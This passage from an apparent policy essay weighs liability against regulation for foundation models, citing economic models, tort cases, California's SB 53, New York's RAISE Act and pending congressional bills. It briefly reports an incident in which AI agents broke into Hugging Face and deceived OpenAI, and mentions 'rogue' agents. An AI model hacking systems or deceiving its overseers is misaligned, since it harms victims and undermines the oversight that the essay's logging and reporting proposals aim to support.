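| Basic testing required, no liability | Basic testing | Basic testing | $17m |
| Thorough testing required, no liability | Thorough testing | Thorough testing | $16m |
| Basic testing required, plus strict liability | Basic testing | Thorough testing | $15m |

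Under liability alone, the small developer doesn't test, because basic testing costs $1m and saves it only $800,000 in expected damages. A required minimum corrects this, while liability still leads the large developer to do more than the minimum. Liability also lowers the best standard. A regulator acting alone should require thorough testing from both developers, but with liability it can require only basic testing and spare the small developer a test that isn't worth its cost.

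Shavell shows that the best combination of liability and regulation depends on how much liability is weakened by firms that can't pay or that escape suit. If firms always face suit and can pay in full, liability alone is best. If liability is somewhat weaker, using both is best. If it is very weak, no firm does more than the regulatory standard requires, so adding liability to regulation changes nothing.

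The right mix of liability and regulation for foundation models therefore depends on the size of the harm. Society can rely heavily on liability for poisonings and faulty medical software. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200bn catastrophe, no threat of damages could make the $5bn developer adopt the comprehensive safety regime. A regulator that required the regime would reduce society's expected cost to $0.4bn.

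In Shavell's model, the regulator can see whether a firm has met the standard, which is often difficult with AI. Liability can at least reduce the cost of a badly chosen standard. In the five-source example, the expected cost to society was about $5.9m when the regulator required only data checks. A strictly liable developer would do those checks and also fix fine-tuning, reducing the cost to about $4.9m.

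### When developers can't predict what a court will require

Uncertainty about the negligence standard is another reason to use both liability and regulation. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson showed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) that firms may take too little or too much care if they are unsure what standard a court will apply. A regulatory minimum can correct the problem of too little care. Like Shavell, they found that this minimum should be lower than the standard that would be best if regulation were used alone.

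Suppose the developer in the five-source example thinks a jury would find it negligent 30% of the time if it skipped the $1m precaution for fine-tuning, and 20% of the time even if it took the precaution. The developer would then expect to pay $1.5m in damages if it skipped the precaution, and $1.6m if it took it ($1m for the precaution and $0.6m in damages). So it skips the precaution, and society's expected cost rises from $4m to $5m. A rule requiring the precaution would solve the problem, but only if the regulator knew which precaution to require.

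The same uncertainty can lead developers to waste effort. Suppose a developer has already fixed fine-tuning. A $500,000 report that improved nothing would still save it $600,000 in expected damages if the report convinced every jury that the developer had been careful.

### Rules that don't depend on the source of failure

A data standard helps only if the failure begins in the data, but other advance rules help whichever part of the model fails. Several also provide something that liability requires.

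Requiring developers to keep logs would preserve the conversation that the bromide patient's doctors never saw. It would also stop a developer from reducing its liability by deleting records early. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended a related rule to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he wants developers to preserve agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out as they work. Logging rules can't do much about models that people download and run privately, and they need limits to protect users' privacy.

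Incident reporting helps people who never learn that a model harmed them, and lets a regulator compare failures at different companies. But a developer may write vague reports if claimants can use them in court. American aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a suit for damages, while letting them use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let engineers discuss causes more freely without hiding the facts from victims.

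Mandatory testing can remove the reward for staying ignorant. In the earlier example, a developer that chose to test was $2.4m worse off because its results made it easier for victims to prove their case. If the law requires the test, the developer can't avoid having those results. It then expects to pay $3.4m if it fixes fine-tuning and $4m if it doesn't, so it makes the fix.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed such a rule in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators were pressing for a vote in September 2026.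 The bill describes the dangers by their results, such as loss of control or a foreign adversary using a model as a weapon, so officials would not have to guess the cause. But it also lists serious damage to labour markets, which a pre-release test could hardly measure. Any test can also miss a failure that nobody thought to look for, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

Mandatory insurance would help victims get paid whichever component failed. But no insurer offers cover for a $200bn catastrophe, so requiring that much would in practice ban the release. A smaller requirement would guarantee payment only for more ordinary accidents.

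### What happens in court when a developer breaks or follows a rule

A safety rule can make a negligence claim much easier to prove. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself, or negligence per se. California courts instead presume negligence and let the defendant rebut it. If a chatbot's developer broke a suitable rule, a person harmed by the chatbot could use either approach to avoid a dispute about what a reasonable developer would have done.

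A claim based on a broken rule can succeed only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had failed to provide legally required animal pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claim failed because the pens were meant to prevent the spread of disease. The victim must also prove that the breach caused the harm, which is difficult when the developer broke a reporting rule, because filing a report late rarely causes the accident it describes.

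Voluntary promises can also help victims who sue. At the White House on 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call reports that the document sets out controls and audits for companies to use. American courts often let juries consider a company's breach of its own safety policies as evidence of negligence, although a breach alone doesn't prove it.

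A developer that follows every rule can still be found negligent, because American courts usually treat compliance only as evidence of care. A legislature can create a safe harbour, which protects compliant companies from some or all liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, analyse when this makes sense. In their model, as in their later paper, fear of court errors keeps useful firms out of the market, and a regulator can reassure safe firms by clearing them in advance.

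Schwartzstein and Shleifer would exempt cleared firms from all liability if the regulator never clears an unsafe firm. If it sometimes clears unsafe firms, they would grant the full exemption only when the activity is worth having even without the precautions. Otherwise, they would have cleared firms pay reduced damages. They suggest that a full exemption might be right for vaccines but not for aircraft.

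A foundation model is hard to place in this scheme because the same model may be able to help people write letters, which is worthwhile even if the developer takes few precautions, and help someone build a biological weapon, which is not. Regulators also can't yet judge reliably whether such a model is safe. Reduced damages therefore seem wiser than full protection from liability. In the five-source example, if a developer that did the required data checks could not be sued, it would not address the fine-tuning problem, and the expected cost to society would return to about $5.9m.

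### When federal law overrides state claims

Most American tort law is state law, which Congress can override, or "preempt". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a federal law that stopped states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and held that these include the ordinary duties of tort law. A patient injured by a device that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review therefore generally can't sue the manufacturer under state law for failing to make it safer.

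The court decided differently in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A musician who lost an arm after an injection could sue over the drug's warnings, although the same agency had approved its label, because Congress had not included a similar clause for prescription drugs. A federal AI law could therefore end negligence claims against developers without mentioning negligence. Losing those claims might be acceptable if a capable regulator reviewed each model first, but weak federal rules could leave victims with neither protection.

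### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law doesn't specify what data or training methods a developer should use, so the state doesn't have to predict the source of failure.

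SB 53 doesn't let victims sue for breaches, and it doesn't protect companies that comply from liability. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1m for each violation, which is small compared with the cost of serious safety work. A claimant might cite a developer's failure to follow its published plan as evidence of carelessness. Most victims would find it harder to establish negligence per se, because the law targets disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of damage. Even the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it may not have been reportable unless the agents' deception of OpenAI was serious enough to qualify.

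New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was close to a negligence standard the state could enforce before an accident. Later amendments removed it and brought the law much closer to SB 53, although developers must report incidents faster, within 72 hours. Like SB 53, the law leaves injured people to rely on ordinary tort claims.

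### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the federal liability bills. Those still pending when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. This would settle nationally a question the judge in *Garcia* could answer only for one case. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal government could all sue, for example over defective design or a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, as described in Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so it wouldn't replace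 state tort law in general.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. But some claims under the bill require a failure to take reasonable care, so it would burden developers less than strict liability for every injury would.

Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, after the Hugging Face break-in, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the main federal law against hacking, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An agent's operator would be liable if it knew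 that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

Under the bill's "should have known" test, a victim like Hugging Face would no longer have to prove that anyone at the developer knew about the attack. A developer also could not escape liability by never checking what its agents could do. But the bill applies the same test to criminal charges, and prison is a harsh penalty for carelessness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that the need to prove intent can limit the use of criminal law against AI companies, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

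A House Democratic proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This matters because people harmed by a model are often not its users.

Other senators have discussed combining advance rules with a standard borrowed from negligence. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary might gain the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to find the likely sources of failure, and the government could challenge their work before an accident. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*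 (Stan, 2026). Whether it would also override tort claims would depend on how Congress defined state AI laws. A sentence preserving state tort claims would prevent a court from reading that definition as broadly as the Supreme Court read "requirements" in *Riegel*.
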